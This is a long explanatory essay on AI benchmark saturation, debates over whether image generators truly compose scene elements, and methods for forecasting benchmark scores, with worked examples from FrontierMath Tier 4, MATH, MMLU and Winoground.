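Longer tasks are another option, such as a run of card games in which a player has to learn from earlier ones, or a software project that would take people weeks. Tests could also require work that is hard to grade, such as a law review article. Epoch suggests using judges who already assess human work, as at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded the AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. The last option is tasks beyond what experts can do, such as unsolved mathematical problems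 whose solutions a computer can check.

Scores on a new benchmark are therefore more likely to rise fast if it is a text-only exam with short answers than if it depends on seeing how objects fit together, as the image-composition prompts did. The last two options also leave no obvious threshold for "superhuman", because judges may disagree or no human may have solved the problem.

### The benchmarks that fell slowly

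The main objection to this argument is that lists of benchmarks AI has beaten leave out the slow ones, such as a test that still has room for improvement after three years. Estimates of the next benchmark's life based on these lists will therefore be too short. Akhtar and colleagues placed 31 benchmarks outside their two highest saturation bands, which shows how many tests such lists can miss. The 31 include ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, which were made by experts and had been in use for years.

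The best reply is to choose examples by features that were visible at the start, rather than by how they ended. The relevant question is then how long text-only, easily graded tests have lasted recently, and Epoch says many of them are saturated. Slow progress on image tests or long projects doesn't count against this narrower claim. Some old benchmarks that lasted a long time don't count against it either, because the models tested on them were much weaker for most of that time.

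SimpleBench doesn't fit this reply well. Its questions are text-only and multiple-choice, and they need common sense more than expertise, so models should saturate it quickly. Yet Epoch reports that models needed about a year and a half to approach the average human score. Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in saturation between tests with fixed answer choices and tests with open-ended answers. This doesn't directly contradict Epoch, because an open-ended answer can still be easy to grade, such as a number in a mathematics problem. But it doesn't support the idea that format determines how long a test lasts.

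Epoch also drew its categories after seeing which tests models had already beaten, so some of the original problem returns. The categories' value depends on how well they predict later results, and a little evidence supports them so far. Six months after Epoch wrote that visual reasoning seemed to lag behind reasoning in text, Kelly and colleagues found that most of their models' errors were in visual perception.

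## The case that a high score does not show the ability

Even if AI systems reach superhuman scores as soon as the optimists expect, the scores may not show whether the systems can combine parts in general. Gary Marcus argued this in July 2025, the day after Alexander announced that he had won the 2022 bet. Marcus had stayed out of the bet because he thought developers could fix a model's failures on any known set of prompts without solving the general problem.

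### Marcus's argument

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. The bet's five prompts had been public for three years, and Marcus points out that any prompt in circulation may end up in training data. Developers can also pay contractors to produce extra examples of whatever a model gets wrong.

Outsiders can't check whether this happened with the bet's prompts. The generator seems unlikely to have just memorized five pictures, because it also handled variations. Marcus asked for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and got it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten reworded two of Marcus's prompts from 2022, and ChatGPT correctly drew a stack of colored blocks and a horse riding a cowboy. Training on thousands of similar scenes could also explain these successes, but such training differs less from learning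 the ability as it covers more variations.

Marcus's next premise is that success on known prompts doesn't carry over to new ones. He tried new prompts and found half a dozen clear failures in under an hour. But his prompts were also harder than the bet's, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to novelty. A fair comparison would need old and new prompts of equal difficulty.

Marcus also argues, following the psychologist John R. Anderson, that you can't tell from a few outputs how a system produced them. A child who answers "56" to 7 × 8 may have worked it out or learned it by heart. The same point limits what Marcus can conclude from failures. When an image generator gives a bear the wrong number of heads, the error may have occurred in interpreting the request or in drawing the image.

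Marcus's objection to inferring mastery from the win would hold even without contamination. Five prompts are a tiny sample of the scenes people can describe, and the bet counted only the best of ten pictures. Vitor himself wrote, in a comment on a post by Marcus (2022), that this rule made the bet too generous to Alexander.

### Five characters on a stage

Marcus's main counterexample is a prompt for a stage scene with five characters in a set order, starting on the left: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear two heads and the bicycle one wheel. GPT-4o also failed to diagnose the errors in its own pictures.

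Four failures wouldn't have settled a bet under Alexander's rules. If a generator gets each of five characters right 60% of the time, independently, it gets the whole scene right about 8% of the time ($0.6^5 \approx 0.08$). It would fail four times in a row about 72% of the time, but would still have a 55% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten. Marcus reports similar errors on every try, which suggests that the tries weren't independent and that extra attempts would have helped less than this calculation implies.

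Marcus offered Alexander a new bet and predicted that "such counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027", which he attributed to inherent limitations of large language models. The forecast has a date but doesn't specify the prompts, a threshold or a judge. "Easy" most naturally means as easy as it had just been for Marcus, who found about six failures in an hour that a teenager could spot. If a tester tries one prompt a minute, an image generator that gets 90% of them right will still produce about six failures in an hour. So the forecast could come true even if generators handle most unusual scenes.

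### Image generators in 2026

Image generators now do well on simple compositions. GenEval, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether they can draw a few objects with given colors, numbers or positions. The best scores have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90, according to *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026). The true figure may be higher, because GenEval's automatic scorer rejects many good pictures. *EPIC* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 pictures that the scorer had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct.

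Hu and colleagues then wrote 801 much harder prompts. One asks for a compass on a boat, with the needle pointing toward the setting sun. The table shows the percentage of pictures that met every requirement. "Counterfactual" prompts contradict common sense, such as a losing football team celebrating its defeat. "Calculation" prompts require the system to do some arithmetic, such as 23 dice that add up to 131.

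| System | All prompts | Counterfactual | Calculation | Spatial and 3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Image-1 (2025) | 5.2 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (2025) | 6.0 | 10.1 | 2.9 | 10.7 |
| GPT-Image-2 (2026) | 10.2 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (2026) | 14.9 | 23.0 | 6.5 | 18.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 33.0 | 55.8 | 12.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google, 2025) | 23.9 | 27.8 | 38.1 | 11.2 |
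| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 40.5 | 38.4 | 58.4 | 26.7 |

GPT-Image-1, OpenAI's name for the 4o generator that won the bet, fails about 95% of these prompts, which supports Marcus's view that the win did not show mastery. But the table also counts against his claim that success doesn't carry over to new prompts. Hu and colleagues published the prompts after all these systems had come out, so the systems can't have trained on the published set, yet OpenAI's image models nearly tripled their score between 2025 and 2026. If the researchers favored prompts that the newest models failed, the real improvement was larger.

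The low scores don't show that AI lacks an ability most people have. The paper gives no human scores for drawing these scenes, and one type of prompt requires drawing a molecule's structure from a line of chemical code, which few people could do. Grading errors probably explain little of the low scores, since the automatic grader agreed with human raters on about 95% of the sampled checks.

GPT-Image-2.5's score on calculation prompts rose from 6.5% to 55.8% when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote each prompt first. For many of these prompts, the image model could evidently draw the scene once a language model had worked out what should be in it. Rewriting didn't help with spatial prompts. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, did best overall by writing a program that draws the picture. These results make it harder to blame LLMs for the failures, as Marcus does in his forecast, because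 adding a strong LLM raised the scores most.

*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) gives Nano Banana Pro 84.8 out of 100. Its 48 prompts describe real photographs, so none asks for something unrealistic, such as a five-legged dog. The scoring also allows partial credit, and one picture of a "car-shaped mailbox" scored 50 although the mailbox didn't look like a car. The leading systems lost points mainly for miscounting objects and distorting shapes.

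Human preference is also a poor guide to accuracy. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Images 2.0 took the largest lead ever recorded on Image Arena, where people choose between pairs of pictures. Nano Banana 2 was second, but it scored higher on the GenOlympiad prompts, with 12.4% against 10.2% for the OpenAI model, which is listed there as GPT-Image-2.

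In individual trials, ChatGPT Images 2.0 has got some unusual prompts right and others wrong. A picture it made, which Willison (2026) shared in April, correctly shows a horse riding an astronaut, who is riding a pelican, which is riding a bicycle. But when Keleher, in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, asked the model for a spider without its left front leg, it removed a different leg. His attempts to correct this produced a spider with five legs. He had been trying the prompt on new generators since at least 2025, so repeated use of a prompt doesn't guarantee that developers will fix the failure.

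Marcus's forecast has about 15 months left, and it will probably come true on the "six failures in an hour" reading. Spiders with the wrong leg missing are the sort of failure he had in mind, and the best system in the table still fails most of the GenOlympiad prompts. Rapid improvement is possible, since rewriting alone more than doubled one model's score. But generators would have to become very reliable for a determined critic to find almost no failures in an hour.

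### Stored fragments or composed steps

Researchers have tried to answer Marcus's question about mechanism with simpler tasks, where they can control the training data. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplying multi-digit numbers, working out from clues who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two neighbors. Each solution is a series of small steps, so the researchers could make the problems larger and see where the models failed. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications right when both numbers had three digits.

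They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, and on smaller sets of the other two kinds. It then did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training examples that spelled out every step didn't fix this, and neither did far longer training on multiplication.

Dziri and colleagues found that the partial calculations behind the models' correct answers had appeared in the training data much more often than those behind wrong answers. They concluded that the models were matching stored fragments of computation instead of composing steps. The evidence is only a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier ones. When GPT-3 multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from its training, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one error in the written steps, which is a more direct sign of memorization.

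The paper adds a mathematical argument that longer problems will defeat such models. If each of $n$ steps goes wrong independently with probability $\epsilon$, the chance of a flawless solution is

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of getting every step right is 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500. The same argument would apply to a person who never checks their work. It assumes that a solver rarely recovers from a mistake, so it doesn't rule out success by systems that check their steps or write a program to do the calculation. Dziri and colleagues themselves recommended adding ways to plan and refine answers, and the gain from rewriting image prompts in 2026 is what one would expect if planning helps.

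Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained ordinary neural networks on artificial tasks. They made each task by mixing a few modules, each a small set of numerical weights, into one function. The network received a description of the mix and an input, and had to compute the output. A stock of 16 modules gives 560 ways to choose three, even before varying how much of each goes into the mix.

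The researchers kept some mixes of modules out of training and measured how well the network predicted their outputs. They varied the number of modules, the share of tasks held back, the size of the network and the way they described the task. Larger networks and more training tasks improved predictions on the unseen mixes. With 16 modules and up to three per task, a large enough network explained at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs for all six ways of describing the task. The number of training tasks needed also grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, so the networks weren't memorizing every mix.

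This worked only when the training data covered the modules well. Every module had to appear in training, and every group of modules had to appear at least sometimes in combination with modules outside the group. Performance also dropped when some modules were rare. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network of modest size can represent the general solution, but not that training will always find it.

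The two papers don't contradict each other, because they tested different kinds of generalization. Dziri and colleagues tested models on longer or wider calculations than they had seen, while Redhardt and colleagues tested them on new combinations of familiar parts, with no increase in length. A system could be good at the second and bad at the first. Neither result settles how far current image generators can compose. *Faith and Fate* tested language models that are now more than three years old, and the 2025 scaling experiments used artificial data whose coverage the researchers controlled. Nobody knows how well the pictures on the web cover the combinations people might ask for.

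Redhardt and colleagues gave four image generators prompts such as an animal with fruit for eyes and a particular piece of clothing, and tried to read the requested parts from the models' internal activity. This worked best for the types of prompt that the models also drew most successfully. The result is better evidence of how the models work than the pictures alone, but more difficult prompts might reduce success at both reading and drawing the parts, without one causing the other.

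In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched the real training data of CLIP models, which match pictures with captions, to find test examples whose combination of objects never occurred in training, though each object did. The models found the right picture for a caption about as often with these combinations as with familiar ones, and they did better when the individual objects were common in training. So contamination can't explain all success on new combinations. But a model can find a picture of a dog and a bicycle without detecting which is riding the other, and the researchers caution that their result may not extend to matching several objects with their properties.

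If rare parts cause the failures, we should expect models to fail on five-legged dogs and three-headed bears, and more examples might fix this. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) argue in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* that more of the same data won't be enough, because training data contain almost no explicit negations, such as "a bicycle with no wheels", and current architectures are fundamentally unsuited to discrete logic. The results of Redhardt and colleagues count against the general form of the claim about architectures, since ordinary networks did learn to combine discrete parts. But those results don't show that image generators will learn negation from captions that rarely contain it.

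### Failures that keep changing

Marcus's critics reply that his examples keep changing as AI solves the old ones. In 2022 he wrote about models that couldn't draw a horse riding an astronaut. Marcus and Davis (2024) report in *Don’t Ride This Bike!* that confusion between objects had become rarer by October of that year, and they put more weight on errors in the parts of objects. By April 2026, in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, Marcus was criticizing the brakes and gears on a tall tandem bicycle with a rack and panniers, and he conceded that the average human couldn't draw it either.

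The best evidence for the critics comes from Marcus's co-author, the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), Davis repeated 17 of the pair's prompts from 2022, allowing up to three attempts at each and giving feedback after every error. ChatGPT failed 11 in November 2024 but only four in July 2025, and most of its wrong pictures were closer to correct than before. In July it drew a rabbit with four ears and a violin with no bridge correctly on the first attempt, after previously failing three times at each.

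Even some of the four remaining failures depended on details that the original prompts had not mentioned. Davis rejected a bicycle with orange pedals because only one pedal was visible, and a bicycle with no wheels because its chain was wrong. The prompts had been public since 2022, so contamination is possible. But OpenAI had also replaced ChatGPT's image generator between the two runs, and a better generator is a simpler explanation for so many improvements at once than special training on each prompt.

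Marcus answers that he changes his examples on purpose. In *Image generation*, he explains that he asked for a tree on top of a monkey because developers might have trained on his well-known horse and astronaut example. His claim since 2022 has been about a general kind of failure, not particular prompts. In *What scaling does and doesn’t buy you*, he notes that he and Davis had already made compositionality a major theme of a 2019 book, and that newer models still got parts and wholes wrong.

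This is a good defense against the charge of inconsistency, since a critic who kept using solved prompts would learn nothing. But Marcus can still attribute each success to training and each failure to a lack of understanding. The failures he relies on have also moved from simple relations between two objects to mechanical details that only a cyclist would notice. He and his critics could avoid this problem by agreeing on a few hundred prompts in advance, keeping them private, and giving them to each new generator and to a group of human illustrators. Marcus could then predict a failure rate for the end of 2027, and a low rate would count against him even if an hour's search still turned up six mistakes.

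## The case for extrapolating scores with wide margins

A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark score without deciding whether Alexander or Marcus is right about what the scores mean. On another view, near-term scores are fairly predictable from recent trends, the usual pace of progress on similar tests, and improvements researchers are already working on, as long as the forecaster gives a wide range. One success for this view came on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which runs the test, reports that the median forecaster in a survey came within a point of the best score for 2025.

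Impressions of how hard a test is can be a worse guide than extrapolation. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author wrote problems for FrontierMath after its launch, reports that people at the launch expected the test to remain hard for AI for years, with scores no higher than 5%. Within months, AI systems were scoring 10% to 25%.

### The logit scale

The simplest way to extrapolate is to draw a straight line through past scores and extend it. But the line eventually passes 100%, and it ignores the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow. Forecasters can avoid both problems by converting each score $p$, written as a fraction, to its logit:

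$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of a right answer, so a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If a score $s$ follows the simple S-curve, with $ds/dt = k\,s(1-s)$, its logit rises at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{1}{s(1-s)}\cdot\frac{ds}{dt} = k,$$

which is constant. A straight line on the logit scale is therefore an S-curve on the ordinary one. Going up by one logit takes a score from 50% to 73%, and further steps of the same size take it to 88% and then 95%.

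The logit scale can't represent scores of 0% or 100%, because their logits are infinite. Near those scores, a single extra right answer can change the logit a lot.

### A worked example: FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the original set of 50 problems, two of them public and 48 used for scoring. Some FrontierMath problems would take a specialist several days. The closest thing to a human baseline comes from the easier tiers, where a group of about 40 strong undergraduates and experts averaged 19% on 23 problems, according to the consultancy Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

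When Epoch announced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was 6.25%, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI's o4-mini earned that score by solving three of the 48 problems. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that most leading models scored zero, so a forecaster couldn't have put those scores on a logit scale.

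In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported a new record of 23 out of 48, or 48%, for a system that runs several lines of investigation in parallel. Epoch's staff entered the problems, which the developers didn't see. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% for the new model of that name. Vellum, a software company, reproduces the more exact figure of 97.6%. By then Epoch had corrected the test and was scoring 41 private problems, so 97.6% means Astra solved 40.

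Suppose a forecaster in May had used only the July and May scores to predict September's record. A straight line gives

$$47.9 + 4 \times \frac{47.9 - 6.25}{10} \approx 65\%.$$

On the logit scale, the May score is $\ln(23/25) = -0.083$ and the July score is $\ln(3/45) = -2.708$. The difference is 2.625 over ten months, so four more months add 1.050:

$$-0.083 + 1.050 = 0.967, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.967}} \approx 72\%.$$

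If the forecaster rounds the July score down to 5%, the logit line gives 74%. The line would have given 70% if o4-mini had solved one more problem, and 76% if it had solved one fewer.

The two lines were too low by 33 and 25 points. At the logit line's pace, the record would not have reached 97.6% until July 2027.

The logit line isn't always the better choice. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. A straight line through the July and January scores gives 48% for May, the actual score, while a logit line through the same two gives 62%.

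### How the correction changed the comparison

The September score comes from a different set of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If a system couldn't get credit for any of those 19, the highest possible score on the original 50 was 62%, which is below both forecasts.

Digital Applied lists the AI co-mathematician at 75.6% on the corrected set, up from 48% on the old one. The table shows the forecast if it starts from 75.6% and keeps the old pace.

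| Starting score for May 2026 | Straight line to September | Logit line to September | Reported for September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 47.9%, original problems | 65% | 72% | – |
| 75.6%, corrected problems | 92% | 90% | 97.6% |

Most of the shortfall disappears, leaving two or three problems out of 41, though that is still a large gap in logits near the top of the scale. The adjusted forecasts are rough, because the pace of progress may have differed on the corrected set. The 75.6% also comes from a secondary leaderboard, with a stated error of 6.7 points.

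Digital Applied argues that the errors had mostly caused right answers to be marked wrong, since scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar. Its main example is GPT-5.5, which went from about 35% to 72.5%. That is a gain of about 13 solved problems, from 17 to about 30, but Epoch corrected only 12, and removing problems can't add right answers. Even if the model solved every corrected problem, chance or different test settings may also have contributed.

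A forecaster who knows that flawed items limit the score to a ceiling $c$ can replace the logit with

$$\ln\frac{p}{c-p}.$$

With a ceiling of 62%, this gives a September forecast of 58% on the original problems, or 93% of the sound ones. That would have been a good forecast, but making it required knowing how many problems were flawed. According to Digital Applied, early human reviews had found errors in only about one problem in 20, which implies a ceiling of 95%. That would have lowered the forecast only slightly from the one without a ceiling, to 71%.

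Traders also expected much lower scores. At one point, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that the record would be 90% or higher at the end of 2026. It gave the same chance to a record below 40%, so these odds probably date from before the 48% result in May. Under the market's rules, an updated problem set replaces the original if it has "comparable difficulty", so traders were betting on both AI progress and possible corrections to the test. They could also reasonably dispute whether a test is comparably difficult once it no longer marks right answers wrong.

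### Other ways a fitted line can fail

A line always fits two scores perfectly, so the fit can't be used to estimate how large the error might be. Adding more scores helps less than one might expect, because the best published score stays flat until someone releases a better system and then jumps. A forecast for a particular month therefore depends heavily on release dates.

Taking the maximum also picks out lucky runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison of several leading models, reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both. Suppose five equally good systems each take a test once, and luck typically moves a score by 5 points. The highest of the five scores will be about 6 points above the systems' true level on average. If ten more developers enter equally good systems, the record will probably rise without any improvement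 in ability.

The way people run the systems can also change. The AI co-mathematician's underlying model scored 19% by itself and 48% with the harness around it. In November 2025, Epoch had also allowed models to process ten times as much text per problem, because they kept reaching the old limit. The line from July to May therefore combines better models with more computation per problem, and the two may not continue at the same pace.

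A new training method or contamination can make the past trend a poor guide. Contamination does not seem to explain Astra's score, although OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems. GPT-5.2 Pro had solved only 18% of the problems OpenAI could see, compared with 50% of those Epoch withheld. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it must have solved nearly all of the withheld problems that remained in the test.

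### Adding up expected improvements

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, starts his forecasts by considering the possible causes of progress. In July 2022 he and his research group spent an hour forecasting the best scores for June 2023 on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and on MMLU. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) sets out their reasoning.

Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, held the record on MATH at 50.3%. The group asked what had made Minerva better than earlier systems and how much more each change could raise the score. One change was to generate many answers to each problem and submit the most common one. When a smaller version of the model made 256 attempts at each problem, it found a correct solution to at least 68% of the problems, about 25 points more than it scored by submitting the most common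 answer. Choosing better among the attempts could therefore add up to 25 points, and Steinhardt thought a gain of 8 was easy to imagine.

After adding the other possible improvements, he put the median gain at 21 points if a large organization tried to improve the score, which gave 71%. He then checked this against the trend. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and another year at that pace would bring it to 85.1%. Progress on other benchmarks had often slowed after large early gains, so he guessed that MATH would continue at 60% of its former pace, which also gives 71%. Because the 60% was a guess, the agreement only weakly supports his estimate.

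Steinhardt also considered the possibility of no significant progress. Developers had published about 1.7 record-setting language models a year, and he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year for major papers on mathematics. If both arrive at random, the chances of none in a year are $e^{-1.7} \approx 18\%$ and $e^{-1.1} \approx 33\%$. If the two were independent, the chance of a year with neither would be 6%. He gave a 12% chance of no significant progress, because a slow year for one would probably be slow for the other, and because developers might not test a new model on MATH.

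He raised his forecast slightly after seeing the predictions on Metaculus. His final median was 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%. The actual record was 69.6%. A straight-line extrapolation would have been about 16 points too high, and a linear extrapolation on the logit scale, at about 88%, would have been 18 points too high. The same methods gave forecasts that were too low on Tier 4, so a forecaster can't correct them by always adjusting in one direction.

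Even an interval 35 points wide can be useful. This one implied that scores on MATH would probably keep rising and that the test would probably not saturate within a year, which is enough for someone deciding whether to start building a harder test. It wouldn't have helped much with a bet on whether the record would pass 70%.

### Steinhardt's audit of his reasoning

Steinhardt later went back over his list to check whether his forecast had been right for the right reasons. The new record on MATH came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. The table compares his expectations with the contributions he estimates in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023).

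| Possible improvement | Points expected in 2022 | Estimated contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing better among many attempts | 8, perhaps 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | 8 |
| A better balance of model size and training data | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2, if anyone built it | 5 |
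| More training data in general | not listed | 2 |

The estimated contributions add up to 18 points, about one less than the actual rise. Steinhardt was fairly satisfied, because most of the improvements he had listed did happen. But his total was close partly because errors cancelled out. The item with the largest expected gain contributed nothing under the rules, because OpenAI's method for choosing among attempts, which added about 10 points, used training data that the question didn't allow. Larger gains than he expected from model size and step-by-step reasoning made up for this.

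The audit also relies on guesswork, because nobody measured each improvement's effect by training a version of GPT-4 without it. Steinhardt based the 8 points for step-by-step reasoning on another team's result, in which similar training raised scores on an easier mathematics test from 74% to 82%.

Improvements can also overlap, which makes it harder to add up the points each would gain. Steinhardt's group estimated that about 30% of Minerva's remaining errors were calculation mistakes. A calculator might fix many of these, and so might a better way to choose among attempts, but a problem that both would fix adds to the score only once. A forecaster who measures each gain separately and adds them up will then overestimate the total gain.

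For MMLU, the record was 67.5%, held by the language model Chinchilla. Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. Those subjects made up 19 of the 57, so a single model that matched the better of the two on every subject would gain

$$(75.0 - 54.9) \times \frac{19}{57} \approx 6.7 \text{ points}$$

and reach 74.2%. Steinhardt gave this a 65% chance of happening. He thought other known improvements could add 5 points, while a slightly slowed version of the past trend would add 10.8, and he settled on a median of 82%.

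GPT-4 scored 86.4%. As Steinhardt had expected, the rise came mainly from a better general-purpose model, though he thought he had underestimated how much a larger model would help. GPT-4 set the record without the better reasoning prompts on his list, and without looking up facts in an outside source, which he had given a 20% chance.

He drew several lessons for his next forecast. A new record-holder can be worse than the old one in some respects. GPT-4, for example, had less mathematical training than its predecessor as record-holder. Companies may use training tricks they don't publish, and a published method may still be untried on the test. He therefore recommends leaving room for "other" causes. He doesn't say how much, but the Tier 4 correction suggests this allowance should cover changes to the test as well as to the models.

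### Predicting scores from computing power

Some researchers predict scores from the amount of computation used to train a model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for thousands of publicly downloadable models on six benchmarks. For each level of computation, they estimated the score that 98% of models should fall below, rather than the average score. This boundary shows roughly what good developers can achieve, without giving too much weight to a single exceptional result.

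The boundary is an S-curve in $z$, the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations in a model's initial training:

$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1+e^{-(a+bz)}}.$$

Here $y_0$ is the curve's lowest level, $L$ is how far it can rise above that level, and $a$ and $b$ set the position and steepness of the rise. The ceiling, $y_0 + L$, can be below 100%. For a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations, the fitted boundary was 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 42% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

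Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four of the benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The fit was worst on the hardest MATH problems, where more than the intended 2% of newer models exceeded the boundary because developers kept finding ways to get better results from the same amount of initial training. New training methods cause this problem for any extrapolation.

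Across all six benchmarks, the average error in that share was 2.2 points, a modest improvement on the 3.6 points for a flat boundary that ignored computation. The researchers checked the curve only at levels of computation that the earlier models had already covered. Someone forecasting the next record usually has to extend the curve to a model larger than any before it, and must also guess that model's size and release date.

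### Predicting scores from a general index

Results from many benchmarks can also go into a single measure of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this by placing models and benchmarks on a common scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses a standard model from educational testing to build an index for mathematics. A system with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly with probability

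$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates stronger systems from weaker ones. Taking the logit of both sides gives $a(\theta-b)$. So if ability rises steadily, the logit for each question rises in a straight line, which is the assumption behind logit extrapolation.

A forecaster extends the trend in ability and converts the result back to a score. Suppose all the questions on the invented Test R have $b = 150$ and $a = 0.1$. A system with an ability of 150 would score 50%, and one with an ability of 160 would score 73%. The ability trend uses results from many tests, so an error in one of them affects it less than it would affect a line through two scores. But the forecaster still has to estimate the test's difficulty, which is hard if every system so far has scored close to zero. Many of the results in a general index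 also come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models.

A single number also hides differences between models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Anthropic's Claude models do worse on mathematics, and better on software engineering, than their general index suggests. Forecasts of a Claude model's FrontierMath score based on the general index would therefore tend to be too high. An index built only from mathematics tests should reduce that error, but it would be based on fewer results.

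## When models passed people on Winoground

The date of a superhuman score can depend on the scoring rule, even when the test and the model stay the same. Each item in Winoground has two photographs and two captions made of the same words. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, October 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had become the first model to pass people on this test, scoring 91.38% against 85.5%. Under the rule that the test's creators set in 2022, the same model scored 69.75%.

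### The test and its three scores

Four experts in language and vision research wrote the captions and chose matching photographs from Getty Images. They made 400 examples, each with two photographs and two captions. Thrush and colleagues describe the goal as matching the images and captions correctly, but they gave their models one photograph and one caption at a time. The model rated how well each pair fit, which gave four ratings per example.

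Let $s_{ij}$ be the rating for photograph $i$ with caption $j$, so that $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$ belong to the correct pairs. An example counts toward each score under these conditions:

- **Text score:** each photograph gets a higher rating with its own caption than with the other one, so $s_{11} > s_{12}$ and $s_{22} > s_{21}$.
- **Image score:** each caption gets a higher rating with its own photograph, so $s_{11} > s_{21}$ and $s_{22} > s_{12}$.
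- **Group score:** all four of these comparisons come out right.

A model that rates pairs at random passes the text test 25% of the time, and the image test equally often, because each requires getting two independent comparisons right. It passes the group test only if the two correct pairs get the two highest of the four ratings. There are six equally likely choices for the top two, so it passes 1/6 of the time, or 16.67%.

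For the human baseline, crowdworkers saw one photograph and one caption at a time and said whether they matched. At least ten people judged each pair, and the share who said yes became its rating. People scored 89.5% on text, 88.5% on images and 85.5% on the group score.

This baseline is higher than one person would score, because pooling ten workers' yes-or-no answers produces finer ratings. A tie counts as a failure, so a single worker would have to judge all four pairs correctly to pass an example. But the baseline also understates what people can do, and Thrush and colleagues suspect that they would do much better if they saw both photographs and both captions at once. In one example, all ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both photographs. That tie failed the example, even though the workers preferred the right photograph for the other caption.

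None of the 2022 models reached chance on the group score. The best, VinVL, got 14.5%, and the worst got 1.5%. The best text score was 38.0%, and the best image score was 20.5%, also below chance. A model can do worse than random if it favors the same photograph whatever the caption. Thrush and colleagues suggest this happened on examples whose two photographs came from the same series, where most models had a group score of zero.

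### Scores under the original rule

The table shows how the scores rose. The first row combines the best results of three models. The other results before 2024 come from a comparison in *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), and the 2024 result comes from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024).

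| Date | System | Text | Image | Group | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2022 | Best of the original models | 38.0 | 20.5 | 14.5 | Rates each pair |
| 2023 | Fiber | 51.5 | 31.5 | 27.5 | Rates each pair |
| 2023 | VQ2 | 47.0 | 42.2 | 30.5 | Asks several questions about each pair |
| 2023 | MMICL | 45.5 | 45.0 | 43.0 | Sees both photographs and both captions |
| November 2023 | GPT-4V | 69.3 | 46.3 | 39.3 | Chooses between two options |
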